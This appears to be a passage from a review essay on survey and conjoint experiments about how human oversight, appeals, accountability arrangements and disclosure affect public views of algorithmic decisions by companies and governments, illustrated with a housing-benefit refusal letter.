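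Every case in these eight surveys began by mentioning the computer program, so the pattern does not come from people discovering that an algorithm was involved. But the surveys ran over four months with different people in each, so some of each gap may reflect who took part. An experiment that randomly assigned people from the same pool to read a case with a safeguard or one that mentioned none would settle whether it does.

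Martin and Waldman's table can also predict the rating of a particular case. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a claim, which is an important decision with a bad outcome. In the survey with outcomes but no safeguards, the starting value, for an unimportant decision with a good outcome, is 42.1. Subtracting 10.6 because the decision is important and 43.9 because the outcome is bad gives:

42.1 - 10.6 - 43.9 = -12.4

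In the survey with both outcomes and safeguards, the same case with a notice scores:

34.3 - 6.5 - 27.4 = 0.4

An appeal adds 8.3, for a total of 8.7. People go from rating the refusal slightly illegitimate to rating it slightly legitimate, and more than half of the rise occurs with the notice alone.

This overstates the benefit, because the two parts of the calculation come from separate samples and because the formula subtracts the same amount for a bad outcome however important the decision is. Without safeguards, a bad outcome lowered ratings by 59.5 points for unimportant decisions and 26.7 for important ones. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get a playlist right and are harsher when it doesn't. Participants' average rating for important decisions with bad outcomes was -3.5, not -12.4. From that starting point, a notice would raise the average by about 4 points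 and an appeal by about 12.

Averages over all five decisions avoid the problem with the formula, though they still compare separate samples. For bad outcomes, the average score was -4.1 without a safeguard and 17.9 with an appeal. For good outcomes, it was 33.2 and 35.8, which Martin and Waldman treat as no effect. People who got what they wanted have no use for an appeal, so the difference between bad and good outcomes suggests that participants saw the appeal as a remedy, not just as a sign of a well-run company. However, a bad outcome with an appeal scored about 18 points below a good outcome with one.

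The appeal raised legitimacy ratings less when the program had relied on something it should not have. Compared with silence, it raised the average from -21.9 to -13.1 for decisions that used the day of the week, but only from -34.1 to -31.9 for those that used race, a difference that may be due to chance. In the surveys that also gave outcomes, an appeal raised the ratings of race-based decisions by about ten points, to -33.2 for bad outcomes and -24.6 for good ones. In these cases, ratings with an appeal were little higher than with a notice, though sometimes higher than with silence, and participants thought the decisions were clearly illegitimate either way.

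The impact assessment may have done so badly because participants learned that the company had done one but not what it had found. Martin and Waldman, citing Edelman, had also considered in advance that people might see such procedures as serving the company's own interests. They did not ask participants what they thought each safeguard involved, so their surveys cannot distinguish suspicion of an impact assessment from not knowing what one is.

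### Decisions by governments

Waldman and Martin reached a result more favourable to human oversight when they asked about government decisions in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). They again recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk and used the same statement and slider. 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and 305 rated the same decisions by officials. Each person rated 30 cases. The decisions were which potholes a city repairs, how a state divides money between schools, where police patrol, what services patients get under the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and which prisoners get parole.

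Every case included an error rate between 10% and 50%. For example, participants read that "upon review" the program had wrongly denied care to patients 10% of the time. At the end of the case, the organisation either notified citizens that a computer program made the decision, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither.

Compared with notice, the human overseer raised legitimacy by 11.1 points, and having neither lowered it by 23.0 points. The average rating was 8.9 with the overseer, -3.9 with notice and -26.4 with neither. Officials who decided without a program received an average rating of -8.7, so participants preferred a program with an overseer to officials alone.

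The overseer mattered more for some decisions than others:

| Decision | Gain from a human overseer compared with notice |
| --- | --- |
| Potholes | +2.3 (not significant) |
| School funding | +8.7 |
| Health services | +12.7 |
| Police patrols | +16.8 |
| Parole | +19.0 |

Waldman and Martin had expected the gain to shrink as decisions became more important, and found roughly the opposite.

The large penalty for having neither safeguard is hard to compare with the company study, where cases without safeguards did not mention the subject. In this study, participants read a statement that the government did not tell citizens about the program or oversee it, which sounds like an accusation. Some of the 23-point penalty may be a reaction to that statement rather than to the absence of oversight, which people might not have noticed on their own.

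Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered an automated decision's score by 10.8 points, about as much as an overseer raised it compared with a notice alone. A program that is wrong 30% of the time and has an overseer should therefore score about the same as one that is wrong 20% of the time and has only a notice. Participants were not told that the overseer corrected any errors. They may have assumed that the organisation hired her after the review to fix the problem. If they did not, they gave the government a higher score for having an overseer even though up to half of the decisions were still wrong.

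### Why the overseer helped in one study and not the other

Compared with notice, a human overseer lowered legitimacy by 6.5 points in the simplest company survey and raised it by 11.1 points in the government study, a gap of almost 18 points. The baseline, type of participant, question and scale were the same in both, so none of them explains the gap.

The government study always told participants about errors, while the simplest company survey mentioned no problems. People may see an overseer as useful when something has gone wrong, but as pointless or even worrying when nothing has. The company surveys partly test this. When the cases included outcomes, the penalty for the overseer shrank from 6.5 points to 0.4, and when they also included race and the day of the week, it disappeared. Information about what can go wrong seems to account for about 6 of the 18 points. It might account for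 more, since a bad outcome, such as a refused insurance claim, is not necessarily an error.

The importance of the decisions probably also contributes. Three of the five company decisions were about adverts, songs and videos, and few people want a professional to oversee those. But importance can't explain the gap by itself. Suppose the overseer's effect was +10 points for hiring and insurance, about the same as for public decisions. For the five decisions to average -6.5, her effect on the other three would have to average -17.5. In the government study, she made almost no difference for potholes, which suggests that people are indifferent to oversight of trivial decisions rather than strongly opposed to it. The best check would be the overseer's effect on hiring and insurance, which Martin and Waldman did not report separately.

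A small difference in wording may also matter a good deal. In the government cases, the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision", and participants had no reason to doubt it. In the company cases, the person affected "is told" that the organisation hired one, so participants could believe that the company had said so without believing that the overseer did anything. Notice leaves less room for such doubt because it consists only of telling people about the program. The appeal is also easier to check than an overseer, since anyone who is refused can try to use it. This would explain why the appeal did better than notice and the overseer did not, and it fits the argument that an announcement is worth more when it is hard to fake. It doesn't explain why the penalty for the overseer disappeared once outcomes were included, because the wording stayed the same.

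Participants may also have judged each safeguard against the others they had just seen. A hired professional looks weak next to the review board and external auditor in the company surveys, but strong next to a bare notice and a government that provides no oversight. Or people may trust a government overseer to work for the public and a company's overseer to work for the company. The two studies cannot test either idea because they differ in the organisation, the decisions and the set of safeguards.

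Of these explanations, only stated problems have direct support, and they account for about a third of the gap. The rest is unexplained. A housing agency deciding whether to mention its reviewing official should probably give more weight to the government study, since it concerns public decisions of some importance. But in a refusal letter, the agency would also be telling someone about its own overseer, as in the company surveys.

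### Job seekers choosing between systems

A newer experiment further tests the idea that people value oversight because it corrects errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States. They published their plan for the conjoint experiment in June 2026. Each participant compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would rather have judge them. The systems varied at random in six features, including the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

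The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Feature | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI suggests, a human decides | AI decides alone | 28.7 |
| Errors on 10% of qualified applicants | 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first, then a human decides | AI decides alone | 25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection (appeal) | Not available | 15.6 |
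| A human option from the start | Not available | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | No explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | Not available | 6.8 |

As in the company surveys, the appeal did better than the audit. The appeal and the human option let an applicant act on her own case, while an audit checks for bias across groups and may leave her rejection unchanged.

Human involvement ranked first in this experiment, unlike in the company surveys, but the human here makes the decision instead of just overseeing a program. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt use this difference to explain why an earlier study of lending found that adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the process was. The difference may also help explain why Martin and Waldman's overseer did so badly. It cannot explain the gap between their two studies, since the professional "oversees" in both.

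Safeguards did not have larger effects when the system made more errors, as they should have if people value them as a way of correcting errors. The effects of the appeal and the human option changed by no more than three percentage points between a system that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejected 30%. The effects of the audit and the explanation changed by less than five points. The effect of human involvement was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, so if anything it was smaller at the highest error rate.

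This counts against the view that people value a safeguard according to the number of mistakes it could fix. They may still respond to learning that mistakes happen at all, as the company surveys suggest. Even the best system in this experiment rejected one in ten qualified applicants, so every version had a stated problem.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt think that applicants may value a procedure partly because it treats them with respect, much as Tyler argues, but say that distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same results. They add that the results could hide an interest in error correction if participants doubted that an appeal would work in a system that makes many errors, or took the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated.

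One comparison suggests that participants paid more attention to whether a human was present than to what the human could do. When an AI screens applicants first, the human chooses only among those who passed, so nobody may ever read the applications that the AI rejected. When the AI only makes suggestions, a human can look at every application. This difference determines whether someone the AI would reject can get a human review, but it moved people's choices by only three percentage points. The preference for having the AI only make suggestions also did not grow with the error rate. An employer could therefore gain most of the approval that comes with human involvement without giving applicants the AI rejects any human review.

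In the experiment, participants chose between two imaginary systems and could not reject both. They gave up nothing to get any of the safeguards, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Choosing a system also does not mean approving of it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 but their intention to apply to employers who use it at 3.24, and 7.8% intended to apply even though they doubted its legitimacy.

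### Who answers to whom

The experiments described so far varied the safeguard and left participants to work out who would be accountable, while others describe the accountability itself. *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* (Li and Sun, 2025) reports two survey experiments that varied how accessible and accountable an algorithm was and how risky the decision was. Accountability had a stronger influence than accessibility on how trustworthy participants found both the algorithm and the bureaucrats. Its effect on trust in the algorithm also depended on the level of risk.

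Access to the algorithm did less for trust than accountability did, which suggests that people distinguish between seeing an algorithm and controlling it. The public may therefore share researchers' doubts about transparency. However, participants may trust an accountable system more because they expect officials to be more careful when someone is watching, rather than because they expect to get an answer themselves.

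Accountability seems to matter more to people who lose. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China about the legitimacy of AI decisions by public authorities. Accountability was most important when the decision brought a loss, while the system's effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good. Martin and Waldman's American data, from at least four years earlier, show the same pattern. An appeal helped with bad outcomes and did almost nothing for good ones. Experiments that describe a case with no winner or loser may therefore underestimate how much accountability would matter to someone like the housing claimant.

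In a Chinese experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 978 participants imagined that they were about to receive a welfare payment. In the scenario, an AI system calculated the amount, staff at the social security bureau confirmed it, and a supervisory group oversaw the process. The researchers varied who had to answer for the system (the AI itself, its developers or the officials who operated it) and whom they had to answer to (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated trust, fairness and acceptance on seven-point scales, which the researchers treat together as perceived legitimacy.

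Participants preferred people to the AI system as account givers, and officials to developers. They preferred citizens as account holders to both political leaders and experts. The differences in trust were small:

| Comparison | Difference in trust (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Officials instead of developers answer | +0.30 |
| Humans instead of the AI system answer | +0.10 |
| To citizens instead of experts | +0.18 |
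| To citizens instead of political leaders | +0.12 |

The largest of these effects is about 0.15 standard deviations, which is less than what psychologists usually call a small effect. The results for fairness and acceptance were similar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because nothing goes wrong in the scenario. The findings about winners and losers support this view.

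The researchers had expected experts to do better than citizens, since experts are more likely to understand AI systems. They suggest that people in China see experts as close to the government and sharing its interest in efficiency. If so, the result may not hold in countries where experts are more independent. The sample also limits how far the result generalises, because participants were about 30 years old on average, said they had a basic understanding of AI, and had high trust in both AI and the government.

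Every participant in this experiment read about a supervisory group, so the results show which arrangement people prefer but not whether having a group is better than having none. The preference for officials over developers is relevant to the housing letter because the official who confirmed the refusal is the kind of account giver participants liked best.

After reading the scenario, participants had to identify who was answering to whom. Of the 1,672 people recruited, 578, more than a third, failed this check, and the researchers excluded them. The participants were paid to read a short text and were asked the question straight afterwards, so a claimant who skims a letter about her rent is unlikely to do better. The estimates therefore apply only to people who had understood the arrangement.

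In the Dutch experiment by Brummel and de Blok, accountability to citizens raised legitimacy, but accountability to politicians made no difference. The pattern was much the same whether people won or lost from a decision, although accountability mattered slightly more to the losers. The experiment was about government organisations in general, not algorithms, but its sample was representative of Dutch citizens. Finding a similar preference in two such different political systems makes it less likely that the Chinese result only reflects local attitudes to politicians.

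Parliaments are among the most powerful forums that Bovens describes, since they can summon ministers and sometimes remove them, whereas groups of citizens can rarely compel anyone to act. The Dutch participants may have believed that politicians would hold the organisation to account but seen no reason to respect its decisions more. They may also have assumed that every government organisation already answers to politicians, in which case they learned nothing new from the text. The result therefore doesn't show that they thought an organisation that reports to politicians is unaccountable. Only a direct question about accountability could distinguish these possibilities.

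## Experiments that promise human review or an appeal

The housing agency tells its claimant that an official reviewed the computer's result, but doesn't say what the official looked at or could have changed. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested a similar assurance in an online experiment about nursing-care plans in Japan. Her paper, *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021), found that the assurance mattered for public trust in AI. The experiment does not show whether people expected a human to answer for a bad plan or only to catch it.

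A human "in the loop" could be a professional who rewrites the plan or a clerk who forwards it. Later experiments told participants more about what the human does, so they give a better idea of how much the reassurance depends on the human's role.

### How much officials decide

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 UK residents between 19 and 23 December 2019, eight months before the dispute over A-level grades. Participants compared pairs of systems for handling permits, chose the one they preferred and rated the fairness of each on a seven-point scale. Everyone judged systems for work visas. Half then judged systems for parking permits that depend on where people live, which gives local officials little discretion, while the other half judged systems for permits that depend on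 need and caring responsibilities, which gives officials a lot.

In every version an administrator processed the application, but the researchers described the algorithm as making 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. The table shows, in percentage points, how much some of the features raised the chance that people chose a system. The figures in brackets are the effects on perceived fairness, which the researchers report in the same units.

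| Feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 (+2) | +3 (0) | +1 (+2) |
| People can appeal | +9 (+6) | +11 (+6) | +12 (+7) |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 (+11) | +15 (+7) | +11 (+7) |
| Information about the algorithm on request | +3 (+3) | +5 (+4) | +3 (+1) |

Giving officials a 75% share of the decision raised acceptance about as much as offering information about the algorithm, and far less than offering an appeal or making the algorithm more accurate. The gain was clearly different from zero only for visas. The effects on fairness were even weaker. A visa system that gives officials no share of the decision but allows an appeal should score about five points higher than one that gives them a 75% share without an appeal.

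Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make up for other faults, such as frequent errors or the lack of an appeal, but they found little sign of this. How much of the decision humans made mattered to people who would rather deal with an official than use an app, but not to people who preferred apps. In the first group, approval of visa systems rose from 47% when the algorithm made the whole decision to 54% when officials made most of it.

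For parking permits that depend on need, the researchers conclude that people want to cap the human share at 25%. A 25% share raised acceptance by four points, while a 75% share raised it by one. The evidence for a cap is weak, because the four-point gain is significant only at the 10% level and there is no similar pattern in the fairness ratings. The preference is still plausible, since an official who judges need could favour her friends.

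Two features of the wording probably kept the effects small. First, it is hard to picture an official making 75% of a decision, which could mean that she decides three cases out of four or that she has most of the say in each. Second, an administrator appeared even in the version where the algorithm decided everything, so the experiment measured the value of giving her more influence, not the value of having her there. In the 2026 study of American job seekers, where the alternative was an AI that decides alone, letting a human decide raised the chance of choosing a system by nearly 29 percentage points. The two studies also differ in country, subject and date, but the large gap between their results suggests that people care much more about whether a human is involved at all than about how much of the decision that human makes.

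### The same human with more or less work to do

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, used words instead of percentages. In 2022 or earlier, they recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about three government tasks: predicting where violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where to settle refugees. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and the accuracy of its predictions from 1 to 7, without learning the outcome of any case.

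The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements, which stayed the same across all three tasks:

| What participants read | Fairness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human sees the algorithm's prediction but always does her own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
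| An algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the procedure 0.20 points fairer than an algorithm alone when a human only sometimes did her own analysis, and another 0.36 points fairer when she always did. They therefore cared about what the human did as well as her presence, and the change from sometimes to always accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain. Both effects are small, at 0.13 and 0.23 standard deviations if the standard deviation was about 1.55, the figure Hermstrüwer and Langenbach use to check their study's statistical power.

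Participants rated the official who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as one who analysed every case herself without it, even though the text had told them that the first official would do her own analysis only in some cases. A study of this size could have missed a difference of up to about a quarter of a point, but not a strong objection to such limited review.

People preferred the most thorough arrangement to a human alone partly because they thought a human and an algorithm together would make more accurate predictions. Perceived accuracy does not explain why they liked the algorithm alone least. They thought it was about as accurate as a human, and their dislike of it barely changed after the researchers controlled for the accuracy ratings.

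Something other than fear of mistakes must therefore cause that dislike. As in the study of job seekers, people could distrust a system that nobody is accountable for, or they could want to be treated with respect.

The type of task may matter too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2021 experiment by Nagtegaal in which public employees rated human decisions as fairer than an algorithm's for complex tasks, but less fair for simple tasks that are easy to quantify. Comparing an income with a limit is one such simple task. If the housing claimant sees her case that way, the official's review may reassure her less than it would in a case that calls for judgement.

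### Child protection in Finland

*AI in the Public Eye*, a conference paper, describes an experiment on automated assessments of what families need from child welfare services, where decisions call for a great deal of judgement. In spring 2024, the researchers asked the public the same questions they had already asked Finnish civil servants. They varied whether the service was open about its algorithm and whether a human was involved in the decision.

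The published study, *Algorithmic governance* (2025), covers 842 top-level administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Openness and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among the administrators. In *AI in the Public Eye*, the researchers had instead predicted that citizens would value openness more than officials do, since the public attaches strong moral weight to transparency.

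Administrators may respond more strongly because they know what discretion involves, or because they would be the ones exercising it. Either way, the people who write letters about human review are likely to overestimate how much those letters reassure the public. The Finnish result is also some of the newest evidence from a representative sample, and neither the use of MTurk workers nor American attitudes to government can explain it.

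### Brief and thorough reviews by judges

Two experiments published in July 2026 test more directly how substantial a review has to be. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal.

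An earlier summary of the project, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), explains that the researchers varied whether the judge carried out a thorough or a brief review, both in courts that used an algorithm and in courts that did not. The courts without an algorithm provide a needed comparison, because a low rating for a hurried judge with an algorithm might otherwise reflect dislike of hurried judges in general.

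Chen and colleagues conclude that people are insensitive to how intensive the review is. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, participants clearly preferred the human who always did her own analysis to the one who usually relied on the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach worked on both projects, so different research traditions probably don't explain the conflicting results.

A better explanation is that the weaker reviewer did different things in the two studies. The judge in the newer study looks at the case, if only briefly. In the older study, the official usually doesn't analyze the case herself, so most people affected get the algorithm's answer without anyone checking the facts behind it. People may care whether a human has looked at their own case, and much less about how long she took. If so, the claimant would mind learning that the official checks only one refusal in ten, but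 not that the official spent only ten seconds on hers.

The study of job seekers does not fit this explanation well, since its participants barely minded if the human saw only the applicants the AI had passed. But they had to infer that nobody would read the rejected applications, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told people outright how rarely the human did her own analysis.

Human review closed the whole gap for White and conservative participants but only part of it for Black liberals, a difference the average result doesn't show. The 2025 summary reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. One possible reason is that people who expect prejudice from judges may think judges are the ones who most need oversight. They would then lose less when an algorithm replaces a judge and gain less from human review.

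### A reviewer who may never have seen the case

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested human review together with explanations and appeals. They analysed answers from 267 participants recruited through the survey website Prolific. Everyone read that a bank had rejected Kim's online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The process was either fully automated or overseen by a bank employee when the algorithm's confidence was low.

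The employee's involvement had no effect on perceived procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if she had no effect than if she had the kind of effect the researchers had considered possible. If anything, participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased when she was involved.

This study was small, with about 133 people reading each version, and a rough calculation puts its margin of error at about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. The result nearly rules out a benefit as large as the roughly 0.36 standard deviations that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found between a human who was always thorough and the algorithm alone. It does not rule out the 0.13 they found for a human who usually relied on the algorithm.

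The weaker of those two reviewers is also the better comparison. Participants did not learn whether the algorithm had been confident about Kim's application, so they knew only that the employee might have seen it.

In written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read about the employee. They wanted someone to look at borderline cases, or a chance for Kim to talk to a person. Others thought automation made the process faster (47 people) or removed human prejudice (39). An overseer who works in the background does not provide a conversation with a person or the neutrality that some participants valued in automation.

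### Final say and mere presence

Participants learned more about the human's power in some experiments than in others. The table shows what participants read and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | The human's role | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Has final authority, reviews briefly or thoroughly | Algorithm decides | Fairness | Closes the whole gap with a human judge |
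| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Has the final say, always does her own analysis | No human can override | Fairness | +0.56 on a seven-point scale |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Has the final say, usually relies on the algorithm | No human can override | Fairness | +0.20 |
| *Algorithmic governance* | Has discretion over the decision | Less human discretion | Legitimacy | Positive, larger among administrators |
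| Horvath and colleagues | Makes 75% of the decision | Processes the case but decides nothing | Choice of system | +1 to +4 percentage points |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Oversees cases where the algorithm is unsure | Fully automated | Fairness | None |

Giving a human the final say improved ratings wherever the alternative was an algorithm that nobody could overrule. Results are much less consistent when a human only "oversees" the algorithm. Such oversight made no difference in Kim's loan experiment. Martin and Waldman found that it did worse than a simple notice in their plainest company cases but better than one in government cases. Aoki's assurance raised trust, even though it too promised only that humans were involved.

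The results may be inconsistent partly because people fill in the missing details differently. Some readers will imagine a careful professional with the power to reject a decision, and will react much like the participants who read about one, while others will imagine someone who approves decisions without checking them.

A human who has the final say ought to increase perceived accountability more than one who is merely present, because someone who could have decided otherwise can be asked why they didn't. None of these experiments tested this directly.

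### When people can appeal

An appeal gives the claimant something to do if the review fails her. In the UK experiment it did more for acceptance than any amount of human involvement, and Yurrita and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their participants read one of three endings to the story about Kim's loan:

- Kim could not contest the rejection, because of time constraints.
- Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would look at the application again.
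- Kim could ask a different human to make a completely new decision from the original information.

Both kinds of appeal made the process seem fairer. Whether and how Kim could appeal explained 14% of the variation in perceived procedural fairness not explained by the study's other factors, a fairly large effect for a few lines of text. The benefit was about the same regardless of whether Kim received an explanation, whether an employee oversaw the original decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

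Participants who learned how much weight each piece of information had carried, and what would have led to approval, rated the bank much higher on informational fairness. The explanation did not make the procedure as a whole seem fairer to them. In the housing case, a letter that explains the refusal should improve the claimant's view of how well the agency informs her, while an appeal should improve her view of how it decides.

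The procedural fairness score averages seven questions, some of which measure something close to perceived accountability. The appeal had by far its largest effect on whether participants thought the decision could be corrected. But this question is almost the same as asking them whether an appeal exists, so the result mainly shows that they had read the text.

With an appeal, participants believed that someone could correct the decision, but they still thought that Kim had little say in it. On a scale from -3 to +3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at -1.84 without an appeal, -0.81 with a chance to object and -0.65 with a new human decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose only from -1.69 without an appeal to -1.21 with a chance to object and -1.30 with a new human decision. Perceived accountability could rise in the same limited way, with people believing that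 a forum exists but doubting that it would listen to them.

The two appeals scored about equally on procedural fairness, although in one of them the same system that had rejected Kim reviewed the case again. Participants clearly preferred the new human decision on only one question, which was about ethics. Companies could cynically take this as a reason to send objections back to the same algorithm, which costs very little, but an algorithm that checks its own answer is not a forum in Bovens's sense.

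Part of the benefit of offering an appeal may come from people's reaction to the alternative in this experiment, a bank that refuses to hear objections because it is short of time. Most real letters without an appeal don't mention that appeals are unavailable, so adding one might help less than it did here.

### When people have to write the appeal

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) is one of the few studies to measure perceived accountability itself, and its result is the least encouraging. It compared several designs for appealing the suspension of a social media account with a version that offered no appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem more accountable or trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. Yurrita and colleagues note that the designs did not improve perceptions of fairness either.

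These participants had to write an appeal, while the other experiments only mentioned that one was possible. They disputed the suspension, but many also objected to the platform's aims in moderating content, its use of automation and its inconsistent enforcement. An appeal can overturn a suspension, but it cannot settle these other complaints. Having to write to Facebook reminds people how much power the company has, while people who only read that an appeal is possible can imagine it succeeding.

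People may also expect less from Facebook than from a government department. The study cannot show whether a welfare claimant who writes to an independent tribunal would be as disappointed. But it measured the relevant outcome and asked people to take part in the process, so it is a strong reason not to assume that the gains in the other studies would last once people start to use an appeal.

Who hears the case might make a difference. In the 2022 Stanford study *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, US Facebook users judged moderation decisions that the text randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than both juries and algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to rank highest because they are independent and represent users. Whether participants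 agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it.

The experiments in China and the Netherlands found that people prefer that officials answer to citizens. The Stanford result is compatible with this, because people can want an agency to answer to the public without wanting a handful of strangers to decide their own case. The result suggests that expertise on an appeal board may reassure people more than representation does, and that a board will win over few of the people whose appeals it rejects.

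### Trust in a review that changes nothing

Langer, Baum and Laux argue that a human's presence can create unwarranted trust. People who learn that a human reviewer is involved tend to assume that the reviewer has the time, information and authority to correct the system. The organisation knows whether this is true, but the public usually doesn't. An agency can therefore gain people's confidence by adding a reviewer without paying for a real review. The people affected may then be worse off than before, because those who feel protected have less reason to complain.

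The experiments with judges support an important part of this argument. If a brief review earns as much approval as a thorough one, an organisation that wants approval has no reason to pay for the thorough one. Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", where token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) also reports that a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

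Governments increasingly rely on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as the default safeguard in current US policy on public-sector AI, in federal and state proposals. He calls the reasoning intuitive and politically reassuring, but doubts that having a person review the output is enough to keep accountability intact.

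People may react to a human's presence by mental shortcut, without thinking about what that person can do. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project that aims to test this explanation, starting from the observation that algorithmic government seems more legitimate when humans are present "in some capacity". Such a shortcut would explain why a judge's brief glance had as much effect as a careful reading. It would be reasonable in ordinary life, where the person behind the counter can usually do something about a problem, but it could mislead people when software has already determined the answer.

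A good reply to this argument is that people may not be mistaken about the review. Participants in these experiments knew that the judge's review was brief or that the official usually relied on the algorithm. They still preferred to have a person involved, and the 2023 study shows that their dislike of an algorithm deciding alone had little to do with accuracy. Perhaps they wanted someone who had the authority to say no and would have to explain herself afterwards. Even a hurried official can meet that wish. If a tribunal can ask her why she confirmed a refusal after ten seconds, the claimant is right to think that someone has to answer for both the refusal and the haste.

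This reply works only if such a tribunal exists and the official really had a choice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that human review can be set up in many ways, some of which fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating the human for those failures. Suppose the software showed the housing official the wrong income and gave her no access to the tax records. She could be called to account but could not explain the error, and the firm that built the software might never have to explain it. The claimant would know that someone answers for the decision but would be mistaken in thinking it was the right person.

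The reply also justifies trust only among people who know how limited the review is. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave lower ratings when they learned that the human usually relied on the algorithm, so an agency with a weak review has a reason not to describe it. The housing letter says only that an official reviewed the result. Neither their experiment nor the one with judges included such a vague sentence alongside the detailed descriptions. If people who read it gave the same ratings as those who read about a thorough review, they would be assuming a level of care that the agency never promised.

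## Experiments on revealing that an algorithm decides, how it works and what its risks are

An agency can also be open about its algorithm without adding oversight, such as a reviewer or tribunal that people can turn to. In the housing letter, it could tell the claimant that a computer produced the refusal, why her claim failed, or how such systems go wrong. Experiments on these disclosures therefore test the effect of openness alone. Most measured trust or fairness, and only two came close to measuring perceived accountability.

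### Naming the machine

One of the two is the two-day experiment by Ozanne and colleagues on a simulated social network. In 2022 or earlier, they recruited 397 people in the United States who believed they were testing a new site for sharing pictures of food. A harassment warning on a comment was attributed to "our automated system", to other users or to no source. Some participants saw plainly harsh comments and others ambiguous ones.

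*Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, a Cornell University press release on Newswise, reports that participants saw less accountability in the moderation system and trusted its decision less when the warning named the automated system rather than other users, but only if the comment was ambiguous. When the harassment was obvious, people trusted all three sources about equally. The source did not affect ratings of fairness and objectivity, or participants' confidence that they understood the process.

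The researchers suspect that people accept a machine's judgement in clear cases, but that doubtful cases make them think about errors and whose interests the system serves. By the same logic, the housing claimant might let a computer compare a steady salary with the income limit, but want to know who is behind the result if her earnings change every month.

The study is weaker evidence about accountability than it first appears, because the researchers treated accountability as the belief that the system acts in the best interests of all users. A platform could do this out of goodwill without answering to anyone, so in Bovens's terms the belief is closer to trust.

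Measuring the effect of disclosure requires a comparison with the warning that named no source, rather than with other users. Unitary AI, which sells automated moderation, summarizes the research in *Human vs. Machine* and reports that participants trusted the automated system about as much as the unnamed source. But Ozanne says in the press release that when there is doubt, people question an AI more than an unknown source. Disclosing that a machine made the decision therefore seems to reduce trust little overall, though perhaps somewhat in doubtful cases.

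"Our automated system" also belongs to the company, while other users are the participant's equals, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for equals over companies and have little to do with machines. A 2022 experiment by Molina and Sundar gives some support to this reading. According to Unitary AI, the experiment's 676 American participants trusted human moderators no more than AI.

*Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* (Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, found signs that people who can see that someone is moderating think their own efforts are not needed and become less likely to step in. If the same is true of public agencies, telling citizens that something already checks decisions could make them less active in checking those decisions themselves.

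### Admitting to the use of AI

Newer evidence concerns people who disclose that they used AI in their own work. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann ran a vignette experiment and a replication, and in both, disclosure lowered trust in the person disclosing. Their 2025 research had suggested the same effect.

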